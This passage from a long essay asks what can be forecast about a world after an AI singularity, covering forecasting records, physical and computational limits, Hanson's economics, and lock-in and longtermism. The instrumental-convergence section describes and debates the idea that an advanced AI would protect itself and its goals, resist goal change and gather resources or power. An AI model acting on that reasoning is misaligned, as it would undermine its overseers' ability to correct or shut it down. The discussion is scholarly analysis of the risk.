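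Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two trivial rules, "nothing will change" and "the present trend will continue". The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. They are a sensible way to forecast most things, but they would have failed badly on the Olympiad, because no AI had come close to winning it when the tournament began.

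The Forecasting Research Institute also hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range views to trust, but participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought the rest of the century would be.

### Vinge's window and its symptoms

In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast whose deadline is now close. In 2010 he repeated those dates and said he still thought a singularity was the most likely outcome, barring catastrophe. This was a minority opinion at the time of the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts 9 percent, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists.

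Vinge gave no probability, but "surprised" can't mean much less than 90 percent confidence in the window. At 90 percent, his forecast will score 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, provided people can agree on which it was. To check that a question is clear enough, Tetlock's team suggests asking whether a clairvoyant could answer it without having to ask what any of the words mean. Vinge's forecast fails this test, because machines can already prove theorems that defeated the best mathematicians, and people still disagree about whether that counts as the event he predicted.

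Vinge's list of symptoms is easier to check. In his 1993 essay, he expected automation to take over increasingly high-level work, ideas to spread ever faster, and true technological unemployment to finally arrive. In 1998 he added that the most effective research organisations would not have a severe shortage of scientists and engineers.

The most interesting symptom concerned software, where Vinge made a risky forecast and got it right. If programmers went on specifying exactly what large systems do, he would bet that progress would stall. If they turned to "non-deterministic, biological approaches", a singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in biological terms. Fourteen years later, in 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field followed. Engineers now train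 the most capable systems on examples instead of writing out their behaviour, and often can't say in advance what a system will do.

The other symptoms are less clear. AI certainly does higher-level work than it did in 1993, and one company can release 372 mathematical results in a day. Unemployment is harder to judge, because Vinge meant to exclude the ordinary case in which jobs move to another sector, and it takes years to tell whether that is happening.

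All of these symptoms belong to the period leading up to a singularity, which Vinge in 2010 considered easier to reason about than the aftermath. Correctly predicting all of them, or the date of the singularity, would not test his claim about the aftermath.

### Do AI forecasters see further?

AI systems have become very good forecasters in about a year. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs with a team of ten professionals, on a scale where 0 means the teams did equally well and a negative score means the AI team did worse. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026, and −0.26 in summer 2026 (the last reported in Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 93 percent of the time. Four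 of the professionals still beat every individual program, and a team of all 274 programs did much worse than the top ten, scoring −12.08.

Other comparisons have produced similar results. In July 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten judged people and AI systems to be statistically tied after an AI finished third in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both, and in September AI systems took the top two places. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses a different set of questions, but its superforecasters' answers date from 2024 and the comparison relies on extrapolating from them.

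None of this shows that anyone can forecast further ahead. The 297 questions in Metaculus's spring contest all had answers between January and May 2026, so the longest horizon was about five months, while Tetlock's longest was 25 years. Nobody has the data to tell whether a program that equals the best people at five months would do better or worse than them at 25 years. Chaos is also a reason to expect modest gains, since even a much smaller starting error extends a forecast only a little.

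AI might let researchers avoid the long wait that Muehlhauser described. They could train a model only on texts written before 1997, ask it Tetlock's questions, and score its 25-year forecasts immediately. They would have to keep every later text out of the training data, because even one mention of North Korea's bomb would give away the answer to that question. A model trained on so much less text would also be weaker than today's best. But the method could produce thousands of scored long-range forecasts, whereas the existing studies have a few dozen questions.

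### Records from one era

Even thousands of scored forecasts would come from a world in which humans made the decisions, and a good record on some questions can mislead about others. In 1997, Tetlock also asked forecasters about the use of nuclear weapons in war. Proliferation specialists put the risk over ten years at 5 percent, and non-specialists put it at 13 percent. No such war occurred, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then recalculated the scores as if one had broken out before 2007. The specialists would have scored 0.85 and the non-specialists 0.73, where a higher score is worse. In that case, anyone who had trusted the specialists because of their record on proliferation would have trusted the group that was more wrong about the biggest event of the period.

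Forecasts based on a long-standing pattern can fail after a major break in history. In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus argued that population always grows until it has used up any gain in food, so most people's living standards can't rise for long. This described the previous few thousand years quite well. A forecaster who had used it as a base rate in every century from the Roman Empire to Malthus's own would have had a very good record. Within about a hundred years it had failed in the industrialising countries, where population and wages rose together.

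The rise of farming and the rise of industry are the usual comparisons for a singularity, but nobody recorded and scored forecasts through either, so there is no base rate for how well forecasts hold up through such a change. A good forecasting record is therefore useful here only if the reasons for its success would still hold after a singularity. Tetlock's specialists did well because governments wanted nuclear weapons for the same reasons in 2022 as in 1997, and because enriching uranium was still slow, expensive and hard to hide. Either condition could change after a singularity. A forecast of what comes afterward has to rest on conditions that greater minds could not change or would have no reason to change.

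## What can be predicted whatever minds shape the future?

Michael Nielsen, the quantum theorist who took part in the 1998 exchange on Vinge's singularity, suggested starting with what no mind could do. He took prediction to mean giving some futures a higher probability than others, so ruling one out counted as progress. He argued that people still know little about what physics allows and can learn more without waiting for a superintelligence. He therefore rejected as defeatist the view that prediction is pointless if superintelligence will make possible everything that physics allows.

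### Limits from physics

One of Nielsen's examples was special relativity, which Albert Einstein published in 1905. The theory implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also signal into the past, so faster-than-light signals are very probably impossible. Physicists can also find new limits in old physics. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s.

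The speed of light limits how closely the parts of a large mind can work together. A signal needs about 42 milliseconds to cross a distance equal to the Earth's diameter. A person would hardly notice that delay, but a machine that thinks a million times faster than a human brain could do twelve hours of human thinking in that time. If two of its parts were on opposite sides of the planet, a message and its reply would take the equivalent of a day. A very fast mind therefore has to be small, or consist of parts that mostly think alone.

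Another limit concerns energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that a computer must turn into heat to erase one bit of information:

$$E = k_B T \ln 2,$$

where *T* is the temperature and *k_B* is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. All the sunlight that reaches the Earth would pay for about 6 × 10³⁷ erasures a second.

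This limit on the energy needed to erase a bit is easier to get round than the speed of light. A machine at 3 kelvin in deep space would need a hundredth as much energy per erasure as one at room temperature, and a computer can in principle avoid most erasures by running its steps reversibly. Even at room temperature the limit allows a lot of computation, since twenty watts, roughly what a human brain uses, could power 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

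In his replies to the 1998 commentators, Vinge warned that some barriers people regard as immutable may be misconceptions, but even he did not expect superhumans to compute effectively with infinite numbers. Physicists have tested relativity for more than a century, and any theory that replaces it will have to agree with the results. So "nobody will signal faster than light" is about as safe as a forecast of the world after a singularity can be, but it leaves out nearly everything people want to know about life there. Nielsen admitted this, and was unsure whether anyone could say much about future politics or economics.

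### Proved and believed limits of computation

Mathematical limits should be even firmer, because no experiment can overturn a proof. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no computer program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A superintelligent program would have the same limit, although it might give the right answer in nearly every case that anyone cares about.

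However, most of the limits that computer scientists relied on in practice were unproven beliefs. Nielsen complained in 1998 that the field had settled almost none of its important questions about which problems computers can solve efficiently. In October and November 2026, AI systems settled several of these questions, which gives an unusual chance to check how well experts had judged the limits.

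| Problem | What experts believed | What AI proved |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers | About *n* log *n* steps is the best possible | Slightly fewer steps are enough |
| Satisfiability: can any choice of true and false values make a given logical formula true? | Many assumed that the hardest cases take exponential time | They take less |
| Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices | Many expected the steps to grow roughly as *n*² | They grow as *n* to the power 9/4 |
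| Computing the permanent, a relative of the determinant, by adding and multiplying | No efficient method exists | No efficient method exists |

The multiplication result surprised David Harvey, a mathematician who had helped to find the *n* log *n* method. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) says that most of the other astonishing claims OpenAI released that day "were at least supposed to be true". The new method replaces log *n* with (log *n*)^(1−ε), where ε is 2⁻¹⁸². Harvey calls this an enormous advance in theory, since for large enough numbers it beats every earlier improvement by a huge margin. It makes no practical difference, because even for a number with as many binary digits as the observable universe has atoms, the formula would save less than one part in 10⁵⁴. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of that day's results.

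The satisfiability result is an even clearer case. A formula with *n* variables allows 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst cases always take exponential time (Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026, explains it for general readers). OpenAI's model refuted the hypothesis, but Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm still tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. A limit that many computer scientists had built on turned out to be false, yet this algorithm would make no practical difference on any machine that could ever exist. Someone may still find a better algorithm.

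Experts also erred in the other direction. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent for matrix multiplication was 2, which would require an algorithm that cannot exist. Doubling the width of the matrices multiplies the work by about 4.76, and no intelligence can reduce that to the factor of 4 they expected.

Part of the trouble may be that people trust round numbers. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) gives the example of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In 1976 two researchers independently found a fast method whose route is never more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest one, and some experts thought 1.5 was the limit because it is such a "pretty number". In 2020 another team lowered the factor to 1.5 minus 10⁻³⁶, which nobody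 thinks is the limit.

Even a proved limit applies only to the kind of machine the proof covers. On 24 November OpenAI also settled how many operations it takes to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. It takes about *n* times the square root of log *n* operations, and essentially no fewer will do. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that this result is for circuits in which every step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. A machine that combined the values in some other way might need fewer operations.

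The most important limit believed to exist is that P does not equal NP, which means that a computer cannot quickly solve some problems whose solutions it can quickly check. This was still unproved in early December 2026. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the result on the permanent, which Anthropic and OpenAI both proved on 23 November, as an algebraic relative that researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP. Aaronson now expects a proof that P does not equal NP before long. Such a proof would guarantee that some problems stay hard for a superintelligence, but only in their worst cases, and the cases that matter in practice might be easy.

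Computational limits affect ordinary life mainly through secrecy. Most encryption relies on problems that people believe are hard to solve, and Aaronson expects some future algorithms to break systems now in use. An older method doesn't rely on hard problems. In the 1940s, Claude Shannon proved that a message is unreadable without the key if the key is random, as long as the message, and never reused. An intercepted six-letter message could be "attack", "defend" or any other six letters, and the intercepted text gives no reason to prefer one over another. Even a superintelligence couldn't read it without the key, though it might well persuade someone to hand the key over.

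### Growth and competition

Economic forecasts are far more informative about how people might live, but they depend on conditions that greater minds might remove. Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, divides human history into eras of steady growth. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people hunted and gathered, and about every 900 years once they farmed. World output now doubles about every 15 years. Farming thus sped up growth roughly 250-fold, and industry another 60-fold. If another such transition came, Hanson expected output to double every week to every month. Dividing 15 years by his own ratios gives slower doubling times, from about three weeks to three months.

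The two past transitions, to farming and to industry, are little evidence for a third. Hanson says the economy doubled nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so a new era would be overdue if industry lasted about as many doublings as the earlier eras. But he also compares industry with the growth of animal brains, which doubled 16 times before humans appeared. By that comparison, the next transition would come in about 2075. Hanson wrote on his blog that the magazine had made him sound too bold when it published his article. In the printed version he "expects" a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but his last draft said only that one just as dramatic "may" follow.

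Physical limits would end growth this fast quite soon. If energy use rose in step with output, about 44 doublings would take it from today's level to everything the Sun gives off. At one doubling a month, that is less than four years. To use more energy after that, a civilisation would have to spread to other stars, no faster than light, so the volume it could reach would grow only as the cube of time. A thousand years into the expansion, the next doubling of that volume would take 260 years. Output could keep growing exponentially only if people, or their successors, got ever more value from the same amount of energy.

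Hanson's argument for a new era starts with the scarcity of human labor. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a cheap substitute for human workers would affect growth more than any improvement to a single industry. He thought the most likely substitute was a brain emulation, a computer model detailed enough to behave like a particular person's brain. The first might cost many billions of dollars and the millionth only thousands. Employers could then add workers as fast as factories could make computers. Human wages might rise for a while in jobs that machines could not do, but if machines could do everything, most people could not live on their wages. Owners of land and of the businesses that supply machines would become enormously rich. Hanson thought a small share of that wealth would be enough to keep everyone else in comfort, but he did not show that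 they would receive it.

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of brain emulations. Because anyone can copy a good worker, competition pushes wages down to about the cost of running a copy. Most emulations descend from a small number of very productive people and spend most of their time working. Malthus's rule that population growth keeps wages near subsistence failed once output grew faster than population. It would hold again in this society, because the number of emulations can grow as fast as the economy can supply hardware.

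Some of this reasoning would work for minds quite unlike ours. Suppose investments double in value every month. Goods that spend a month at sea tie up money that could have doubled, so a trader will buy locally unless the foreign goods cost less than half as much. Hanson therefore expected fast growth to discourage slow long-distance transport. The argument requires traders to prefer more money to less, but they needn't be human or even conscious.

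Much of the rest depends on emulations being copies of humans. Hanson could describe their work and social life from what he knew of people, and he pointed out that his growth forecast requires machines only as capable as humans. His book therefore mostly avoids the minds that Vinge thought unknowable. Vinge praised Hanson's article for "spectacular insights while avoiding much of the distracting weirdness", but added that some weirdness was unavoidable in its later part.

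Selection would apply even to stranger minds. If many minds compete, those that copy themselves and pay for their own upkeep will become more common than those that don't, whatever they think about. But a single dominant power could suspend the competition by limiting copying, setting a minimum income for every mind, or giving everyone a fixed share of the sunlight. Hanson replies that such laws would create a vast black market unless enforcement were global and draconian. His argument is persuasive for human governments, but a superintelligence in control of every computer might enforce the laws easily. Bostrom suspected in 1998 that there might not be several independent competitors after a singularity. If he was right, a forecaster would learn more from the dominant power's goals than from economics.

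### Aims that most goals share

Some aims may be predictable even for a single mind with unknown goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed the idea, now usually called instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A machine whose goal is to make as many park benches as possible will make more of them if it keeps running, has more steel and energy, becomes more intelligent, and isn't given a different goal. The same conditions would help a machine whose goal is to cure diseases or prove theorems. So an observer who doesn't know a superintelligence's goals could still expect it to protect itself and those goals, improve its abilities and gather resources.

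Suppose a machine can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among nine others. If its goals rank the ten outcomes at random, there is a 90 percent chance that its favourite is one it can reach only by continuing to run. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved general theorems of this kind in 2021.

The result depends heavily on how one counts. The world could go on in countless ways after the machine shut down, and a goal picked at random might favour any of them. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined what a superintelligence with random desires would do. He found that rational choice favours acts that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or give it more choices later. He found no similar tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including survival and gathering resources, and concluded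 that the tendencies he found gave at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), David Thorstad, the critic of the intelligence explosion, raised five objections to the formal results. He has also argued that people are too quick to conclude that an agent will seek power because power would be useful to it, and then that it will seek enough to disempower humanity. A million dollars would help almost anyone achieve almost any goal, but few people rob banks, because robbery is risky and most of them care about other things.

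One can reply to Gallow that nobody will choose an AI's goals at random. Companies want machines that run factories and develop drugs, and such work takes time and materials. AIs with goals like these should therefore be more likely to gather resources than AIs with goals picked from all conceivable ones, most of which are bizarre. This reply seems right, but it relies on knowing who builds the machines and why, so it doesn't hold for every possible mind.

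The philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a middle position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that observers often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power until they know what it wants. For example, control of a steelworks matters to an agent that makes benches but hardly at all to one that proves theorems. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The comparison with bank robbers suggests why, since robbery tempts few people because they would probably end up in prison, a risk that an agent nobody could stop would not face. Thorstad's other point still applies, because such an agent might care about the people it could rob.

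Instrumental convergence is much less certain than the speed-of-light limit, but it matters a great deal to people because it bears on whether greater minds would leave them the land, energy and materials they live on.

### A wave of colonisation and a silent sky

Bostrom's boldest forecast in the 1998 exchange was that a superintelligence would start a spherical wave of colonisation that would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Other stars hold nearly all the energy and matter within reach, so going there would serve almost any goal that benefits from more resources. The speed of light limits how fast the wave could spread.

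If singularities usually lead to such waves, it is odd that nobody has seen one. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a wave at half the speed of light would cross it in 200,000 years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old. This is a version of Fermi's paradox, the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why there is no sign of other civilisations. Vinge suggested that civilisations beyond the singularity are out there but too weird for humans to interact with. Bostrom rejected this explanation, and Vinge conceded in his replies that self-destruction would explain the lack of any sign better than the singularity does.

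However strange its minds were, a civilisation that used a large part of its galaxy's starlight would have to release the energy as heat, which astronomers can look for. In 2015, Roger Griffith and colleagues searched about 100,000 galaxies for this heat and found none where a civilisation was obviously using most of the light. The search would have missed minds that used little energy or stored it.

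An empty sky is weaker evidence against very fast waves of colonisation than against slower ones. Suppose a wave sets out from a million light years away at 90 percent of the speed of light. Its first light takes a million years to arrive and the wave takes about 1.11 million, so observers get some 111,000 years of warning. At 99 percent they get about 10,000. Observers in most places that a fast wave reaches would therefore have seen an empty sky until shortly before it arrived, on the timescale of galaxies. The short warning can't explain why nobody colonised the Milky Way long ago, but it means waves may already be under way in distant galaxies.

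People would see the same silence if no other civilisation had ever arisen nearby, and it would then be no evidence about what superintelligences do. If many have arisen, each must have died out, stayed at home or failed to spread far. Staying at home is hard to explain in a civilisation of many independent minds, since a single group that wanted to leave could start a wave of expansion. A dominant power could forbid leaving, just as it could forbid copying.

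Bostrom makes a specific forecast of the shape and speed of the expansion, but doesn't predict what the colonists would do when they arrived. A machine that wanted park benches and a civilisation that wanted room for happy people would both have reason to set out early and travel fast.

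## Can choices made before a singularity settle what comes after it?

In 1998, Bostrom objected to the event horizon thesis mainly on practical grounds. The thesis is that people do not know what follows a singularity and cannot find out. Someone who believed this could not tell how present actions would affect the world after a singularity, and so would have no reason to try to make it go well.

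The objection shows that nobody can consistently hold the strong thesis and also prefer one way of reaching a singularity to another. It doesn't show that the thesis is false, because needing to know what comes after a singularity doesn't make it knowable. Vinge held the thesis and had such a preference. In his replies to the commentators, he hoped for a slow transition because it would be "ever so much safer". He thought one of the few really deadly developments would be a sudden take-off during an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence wins for good. These forecasts of how earlier choices affect the aftermath fit his mild claim but contradict the claim that it is "completely unknowable".

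One can also turn Bostrom's point into a wager. Someone who thinks the strong thesis is 90 percent likely to be true still has reason enough to try to improve the aftermath, because their efforts might matter enormously if the thesis is false and would only be wasted if it is true. But the wager depends on their knowing which efforts would help if the thesis is false.

### The track hypothesis

Bostrom thought people might forecast the aftermath by studying the people who come before it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

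1. The builders of the first superintelligence will give it their own values, unless they make a serious mistake.
2. A superintelligence will keep its most fundamental values.
3. Its technology will let it make the world conform to those values.
4. The most influential people of the time will probably hold one of a fairly small number of values.
5. So the world will probably settle into one of a few goal states, each containing as much as possible of whatever one of those values prizes.

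He called a course of events that leads inevitably to one such state a "track", and the whole argument the track hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, forecasters need to work out what the builders will want, a hard but ordinary question about human beings, rather than understand superhuman minds.

Bostrom treated a mismatch between the builders' values and the machine's as an accident. Such a mismatch now looks harder to avoid, since engineers train their systems instead of writing values into them. AI assistants absorb traits from human characters they resemble, according to *Story Imprinting* (2026), so a system can acquire a character that its developers never chose. Even if builders don't determine a superintelligence's values, the future may still follow a set course, because the system would steer towards some goal state. But studying its builders would not reveal which one.

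In support of the second premise, Bostrom argued that a sufficiently intelligent being would not "revolt" and adopt some worthier goal. He thought the tendency to do so was at most a law of human psychology, and a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. Gallow's finding that rational choice favours preserving one's present desires also supports the premise. But an agent that wants to keep its goal can still fail to do so. A machine built to maximise pleasure might learn enough about brains to find that "pleasure" covers several different things, and its original goal would not determine which to pursue. The builders might also value being open to persuasion, and if a machine inherited this value, its later goals would not be fixed in advance.

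The third premise holds only if a single agent, or a group that agrees, controls the outcome, because competition among many agents could keep any of them from getting what it wants.

Bostrom said least about the fourth premise, which may be the weakest. People seem to have only a few different values only if those values are described in broad terms. Two superintelligences might both promote happiness and still build very different worlds if one counted the happiness of animals and the other didn't.

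Suppose each of the four premises has a 70 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. So each step of the track hypothesis can be plausible while the hypothesis as a whole is probably false. Even so, a 24 percent chance that people could partly foresee the aftermath is far more than the strong event horizon thesis allows.

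### How a society could make its values last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman developed a more careful version of the idea in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume only artificial general intelligence (AGI), not superintelligence, and define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that with AGI, a dominant group could build an institution that pursues almost any chosen values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years, though they don't claim that this is likely.

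They define lock-in as a sharp fall in an observer's uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. The observer is imagined to have watched millions of similar civilisations. Other definitions require that nobody be able to change the feature, but this one also covers a ruler who could change course and never will. Lock-in in this sense is the reverse of an event horizon, because the long-run future becomes easier to predict after it happens. People living before lock-in might be confident that some set of values will win permanently without knowing which.

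The institution must first preserve a record of its values, which digital copies make easy. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1 percent chance of being wrong when a computer checks it. If the computer keeps three copies and uses the majority version, the chance of error falls to 0.03 percent, and with five copies to 0.001 percent. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would store them far apart.

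Even a perfect record may not cover new situations. The Bible, for example, doesn't mention gene editing, and nobody can ask its writers about it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead, either emulations of the founders or AI systems that have studied the founders' wishes in detail. Whenever a hard case came up, the institution could start a fresh copy, explain the situation and ask for a ruling.

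The explanation might change the copy's mind. To guard against this, the institution could brief several copies in different ways and compare their answers. If an argument reliably misled copies, the institution could keep them from hearing it. At the extreme, it could forbid philosophy and halt technological progress. That would make the values very stable, but it might stop the civilisation from leaving the Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

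The institution also has to survive its enemies. Automated police and soldiers loyal to its values would not join a coup, and surveillance could stop anyone from building a rival. The main remaining threats would be alien civilisations and, eventually, running out of resources.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing information and defeating rivals solid. They are less sure that anyone can build AI with the intended values and keep those values from drifting. But lock-in requires an easier version of that task than Bostrom's hypothesis does. The AI can be human-level, its values need only be close to the founders', and a dominant institution with no competitors can take its time. They think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years if no aliens interfered.

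The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), arguing that events within the lifetimes of people alive today are fairly likely to have such lasting effects. One objection is that, short of extinction, the effects of anything people do now will eventually "wash out", and history seems to support this, since almost nothing in it has stayed fixed. MacAskill replies with the example of a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably during the spin but always settles in one slot, to show that a long period of change can still end in a lasting state.

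He argues that the causes of past upheaval could disappear. Rulers die, but a Stalin who could copy his mind might rule indefinitely and staff the army and the Politburo with copies of himself. Children don't inherit their parents' values exactly, but people will be able to choose the values of the minds they design. A dictator could then do without secret police by designing citizens who sincerely approve of the regime. New technology has often disrupted the balance of power, but a civilisation that had already discovered nearly everything would face few such surprises. Conquest might end too if star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, because whoever settled them first could keep them.

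A roulette ball settles because friction drains its energy. MacAskill's comparison assumes that something will just as reliably stop a society from changing, which is what he has to show. His best candidate is near-complete knowledge, but Popper's argument makes that hard to recognise, because a regime that thinks it has discovered everything important cannot know what it has missed. There is also some evidence against the importance of death as a source of change. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Sandberg which suggests that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, and an immortal dictator would have to remove those as well.

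MacAskill expects uncertainty about the value of the future, measured as variance, to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This figure is his own judgement, not the output of a model.

### The arithmetic of persistence

How long an effect must last to count as settling the future depends on how often something comes along to undo it. Suppose a state of affairs faces the same small chance *r* of being overturned every year. The chance that it is still in place after *t* years is

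$$P(t) = e^{-rt}.$$

| Yearly chance of being overturned | In place after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.005% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A yearly risk of 0.1 percent would be excellent for a government, but it leaves almost no chance of lasting 10,000 years.

The same arithmetic applies to how long past trends remain a guide to the future. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates the yearly chance that the world changes so much that past trends stop being a guide. Forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament imply a yearly chance of roughly 0.2 percent, which leaves an even chance that the world will still look mostly like today's in 350 years. Those forecasts cover only catastrophes and explosive economic growth, so the paper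 assumes 2 percent to allow for other kinds of change. At that rate, there is an even chance that the world will still look mostly like today's in about 35 years.

A singularity would make *r* vary over time. It might overturn most existing arrangements and then, if the arguments about lock-in are right, make whatever survived very durable. Suppose a choice made today has a 5 percent chance of affecting which values prevail, and those values then face a one-in-a-million risk of being overturned each year. The chance that the choice still matters 100,000 years later is 0.05 × e^(−0.1), or about 4.5 percent. Without a singularity, at a steady risk of 0.1 percent a year, it would be less than one in 10⁴³. People living just before a singularity may therefore have far more influence over the distant future than people in any ordinary period.

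MacAskill suggests that a regime could lower its own *r* step by step. A world government that was secure for ten years could use them to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". But if the regime has a 10 percent chance of falling in each period, however long the period is, its chance of surviving ten periods (10,230 years) is 35 percent, and its chance of lasting forever is zero. If the chance of falling instead halves with every period, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, the regime has an 81 percent chance of never falling. To have any chance of lasting forever, the regime needs its chance of falling to shrink fast enough that the sum over all future periods is finite. MacAskill gives reasons why this chance might shrink, but he doesn't show how fast it would.

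### Tarsney's challenge

The arithmetic matters most to longtermism, the view that what people should do now depends mainly on how their actions might affect the very distant future. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore thought it irrational to rely on forecasts reaching more than a few centuries ahead. Longtermists reply that the distant future could contain so many lives that even a slight influence on it outweighs all nearer-term effects. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether the importance of the future grows faster with distance than people's ability to predictably affect it declines.

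Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Spent on public health programmes in poor countries, it would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. It could instead be spent on reducing the risk that civilisation ends within the next thousand years. Tarsney makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that all human labour over those thousand years could cut this risk by only one percentage point. The $1 million would pay for two trillionths of that labour, so it would cut the risk by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

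If civilisation stays on Earth and provides 6 billion years of healthy life annually, the grant adds an expected 0.00012 healthy years for each later year that its effect lasts. The effect ends when a later catastrophe destroys the civilisation anyway, or when another civilisation would have arisen to replace it. If *r* is the yearly chance of either, the expected total is about 0.00012/*r* healthy years, which exceeds 10,000 only if *r* is below about one in 83 million.

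That condition is demanding, but it is much easier to meet if civilisation spreads to other stars. Tarsney's model of that case assumes expansion at a tenth of the speed of light, and the grant for survival then has the higher expected value if *r* is below about one in 7,400. Because the number of stars within reach grows roughly as the cube of time, dividing *r* by ten can multiply the expected value by 10,000. The result also depends on how much $1 million reduces the risk. If it cuts the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system comes to support a hundred times as much value as today, the grant has the higher expected value at any *r* below 0.6 percent, even if civilisation never spreads to other stars.

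Nobody knows which of these values is right, so Tarsney averages over them. The best scenarios are so vast that they dominate the average even at tiny probabilities, and spending on survival comes out far ahead. But that advantage may then depend on assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Many people doubt that such small probabilities should decide anything, and philosophers call a willingness to let them do so "fanaticism". One of the paper's reviewers would give some of the favourable assumptions a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident, and he is probably right, but no forecasting record could settle a disagreement about probabilities so small.

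The size of the risk matters as well as how long the effect lasts. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many longtermists regard AI as the leading threat to human survival this century. If the arguments for that threat are weak, problems such as poverty and global health become more attractive to work on.

Tarsney and MacAskill disagree about what kind of change lasts. Tarsney suspects that later generations could easily undo a reform of values or institutions, or achieve it themselves if the present generation fails, so he expects a higher *r* for reforms than for preventing extinction. MacAskill thinks AGI could make reforms as durable as preventing extinction. He also thinks extinction is less final than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation above 50 percent. If none did,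 he gives about the same chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mostly determine who lives here, and its value would depend on whether humans would do better than their replacements, which is the kind of judgement about values that sceptics of long-run reform say nobody can make.

### Cluelessness

Even a person who could make a permanent difference might not know whether it would be for the better. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless form of this problem from a serious one.

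Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay probably changes which child. The consequences then include that child's whole life and all the child's descendants. These effects don't fade, and they are unlikely to cancel out. If 10,000 later effects are each as large as the original kindness and equally likely to be good or bad, their sum will typically be about 80 times as large.

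Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it need not worry people making decisions. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The two possibilities deserve equal probabilities, so they cancel in the expected value, even though the actual effects won't. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is therefore worse than she believes.

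Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children changes the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies treating them as equally strong.

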